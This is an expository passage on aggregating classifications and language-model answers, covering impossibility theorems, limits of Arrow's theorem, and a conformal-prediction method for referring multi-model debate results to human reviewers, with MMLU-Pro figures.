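A similar conflict arises when a group sorts items into classes. Suppose three reviewers must sort three bugs, X, Y and Z, into urgent and routine. Neither class may be empty, because one engineer is waiting for urgent work and another for routine work. Reviewer 1 marks only X as urgent, reviewer 2 only Y, and reviewer 3 only Z. A majority considers each bug routine, so majority voting leaves the urgent class empty and the first engineer with nothing to do.

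With three bugs and two classes, this is Condorcet's paradox in another form. Each reviewer has six permitted ways to sort the bugs, which correspond to the six rankings of three options, and an empty class in the majority result corresponds to a cycle. If every way of sorting is equally likely, majority voting on each bug leaves a class empty exactly as often as pairwise majority voting produces a cycle.

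Maniquet and Mongin proved in 2016 that a group sorting items into three or more classes must have a dictator if it decides each item separately, respects unanimity and never leaves a class empty. In *Classification aggregation without unanimity* (2023), Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues extended the result to two classes when there are at least three items. For cases with more items than classes, they also replaced unanimity with the weaker requirement that any item can end up in any class. The group must still copy one voter, perhaps with the class names switched.

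One way to avoid this problem is to count each reviewer's complete list as a single ballot and use plurality voting. The winning list always has something in every class, because every reviewer's list does. In the example, the three lists tie, and a tie-breaking rule might choose reviewer 1's list and make X urgent. But if reviewer 2 then marks Z as urgent instead of Y, reviewer 3's list wins by two votes to one, and X becomes routine even though no reviewer has changed their mind about it.

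Filmus considered groups that leave a class empty only very rarely. Suppose each voter independently picks a permitted way of sorting the items at random, from a distribution that gives every permitted sorting some chance and treats the classes alike. If there are at least three items, and the group decides each item separately and almost never leaves a class empty, then either it almost always puts at least one item in the same class, or it almost always copies one voter, again perhaps with the class names switched. As in Mossel's approximate version of Arrow's theorem, how rare the empty classes must be doesn't depend on the number of voters.

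The number of items and classes limits how much Filmus's theorem matters in practice. With two classes and ten items, an ordinary majority vote on each item leaves a class empty only about 0.2% of the time if the voters choose at random. With 20 items, that falls to about two in a million. Most people would accept this failure rate, but the theorem requires a dictator only when the rate is even lower. The theorem matters more when a group has few items to distribute, such as three jobs among three engineers.

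Many labelling tasks also don't need the condition. Fioravanti (2024), in *Fuzzy Classification Aggregation*, points out that the impossibility disappears without it. To support the condition, Fioravanti gives the example of a neural network that sees many cat, dog and rabbit pictures and never answers "rabbit". Such a network is clearly unreliable, but that is a reason to check the network, not a reason for a group to reject majority voting on each picture.

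Averages again work when items can belong partly to each class. Fioravanti requires each item's shares to add up to 1 and each class to receive a total share of at least 1. With three or more items, weighted averages are the only rules that decide each item separately, give an item no share of a class when every voter gives it none, and respect any agreement about a class's total share. In the example with the bugs, equal weights make each bug one-third urgent, so the first engineer divides the time equally among them. This works for time but not for a label that has to be one thing or the other. Alcantud and colleagues showed earlier that a kind of dictator returns if every class must have an item that belongs more than half to it.

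The group could also accept several labels for an item. Fioravanti and colleagues studied this case, with each voter proposing one label. They require every accepted label to have been proposed by at least one voter who could have secured it alone, whatever the others did. The result is a *junta*, a fixed set of voters, any of whom can add a label. This differs from an oligarchy, where any member can block a decision. If the rule must also treat all voters equally, it has to accept every label that anyone proposes. A single faulty classifier could then add any label, and all three bugs in the example would be labelled both urgent and routine.

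### What Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out

Tillmann argues that Arrow's theorem rules out a best way to combine models' answers, treating each model's answer as its preference. But in the same review, Tillmann proposes comparing methods by their benchmark results, which already ranks them from better to worse.

When a question has a correct answer, a best rule is easy to define. For each possible profile, it chooses the answer most likely to be correct given that profile. No other rule can be right more often, because none has a better chance of being right on any profile. This holds whenever those probabilities exist, even if errors are not independent.

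Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the best rule, because that rule doesn't have to meet his conditions. Suppose three models rank possible dates for a battle, and option C is the year 3000. Model 1 ranks A above B, while models 2 and 3 rank B above A. If all three put C last, the group might reasonably follow the majority and prefer B. If models 2 and 3 instead put C first, they are probably broken, and the group should follow model 1 and prefer A. This violates independence, because the group's preference between A and B changes even though each model ranks those two the same way as before. But where a model ranks C is useful evidence about how far to trust that model.

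Rozza and colleagues make a similar distinction when they treat models as witnesses to a hidden fact and ask which are credible. Ai and colleagues likewise treat some rules as better than others, since they prove that two of their rules overcome some weaknesses of majority voting under certain assumptions.

A better reason to doubt that one method suits every group is that nobody knows the probabilities exactly and they differ from group to group. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that when models share a cause of error or influence each other, majority voting can be less accurate than the best rule. For example, suppose two models are copies that always give the same answer and are right 65% of the time, while a third errs independently and is right 70% of the time. A majority vote always follows the copies. So do the logarithmic weights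 that are best for independent voters, because they count the copies' answer twice. The best rule makes the third model a dictator, which raises accuracy by five points. If the first two models also erred independently, a majority vote would be right 74.1% of the time and would be the better choice.

Arrow's theorem is more relevant when a question has no correct answer. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that people use language models to deliberate about many such questions, although they trust the models largely because of tests in mathematics, coding and similar tasks. Flechtner found that groups of models had about a third as much diversity of perspective as human citizens' assemblies. Deliberation brought the people's views closer together but moved the models' views further apart. A method that does well on multiple-choice exams may therefore be a poor way to settle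 a disagreement about values.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) cites Arrow's theorem in a setting where there may be no best allocation for everyone to discover. Two models negotiated an allocation. One followed an ethical framework, and the other either had no such guidance or was told to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. Their joint result could meet fairness standards that neither model's own proposal met. But Arrow's theorem is about fixed rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, so it doesn't directly show what a negotiation can or can't achieve.

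### Referring a question to a person

A group of models can refer a question to a person instead of acting on its own result. Wang and colleagues developed a method for deciding when it should. Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds. In each round, every model stated a probability for each option, and the method averaged the models' probabilities.

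The method uses *conformal prediction* to decide how much support is enough, setting a threshold from past questions with known answers. Suppose there are 99 of these and the group wants to keep the correct answer in consideration 95% of the time. For each question, the method subtracts the average probability of the correct answer from 1, so a high number means the models gave that answer little support. It then sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 95th smallest. If this is 0.7, then on new questions the group keeps every option with an average probability of at least 0.3.

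The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the old ones. The new question's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which keeps the correct answer on the list. This holds even if the models' probabilities are inaccurate, although inaccurate probabilities tend to make the list longer.

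If one option remains, the system acts on it. If the averages are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, two remain, and the system sends both to a person. If none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro. When the models disagreed at first, the debate ended in a unanimous wrong answer 23.9% of the time. Counting the questions on which they agreed from the start, the models finished with 586 unanimous wrong answers and 3,434 unanimous right ones. The table shows how many of these the method would have referred to a person after the last round.

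| Subject | Wrong unanimous answers referred | Right unanimous answers referred |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

About 4% of the unanimous answers that the system would still act on would be wrong, compared with nearly 15% if it acted on all of them. But a person would have to check nearly 1,600 questions, about 70% of which the models had answered correctly. The method worked well in physics, but in law it referred almost everything to a person, so it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics it caught only four of the 35 wrong answers, because the models were confident in their shared mistakes.

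A simpler rule did almost as well as the conformal method. Referring every question on which the top option had an average probability below 0.95 would have sent a person 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method also gives the person a list of plausible options, and it comes with the 95% guarantee. But that guarantee is an average over all questions, so an answer that is the only one left isn't necessarily 95% likely to be right. The guarantee also holds only if the group fixes the number of rounds in advance, so a system that saved time by stopping as soon as one option remained would lose it.
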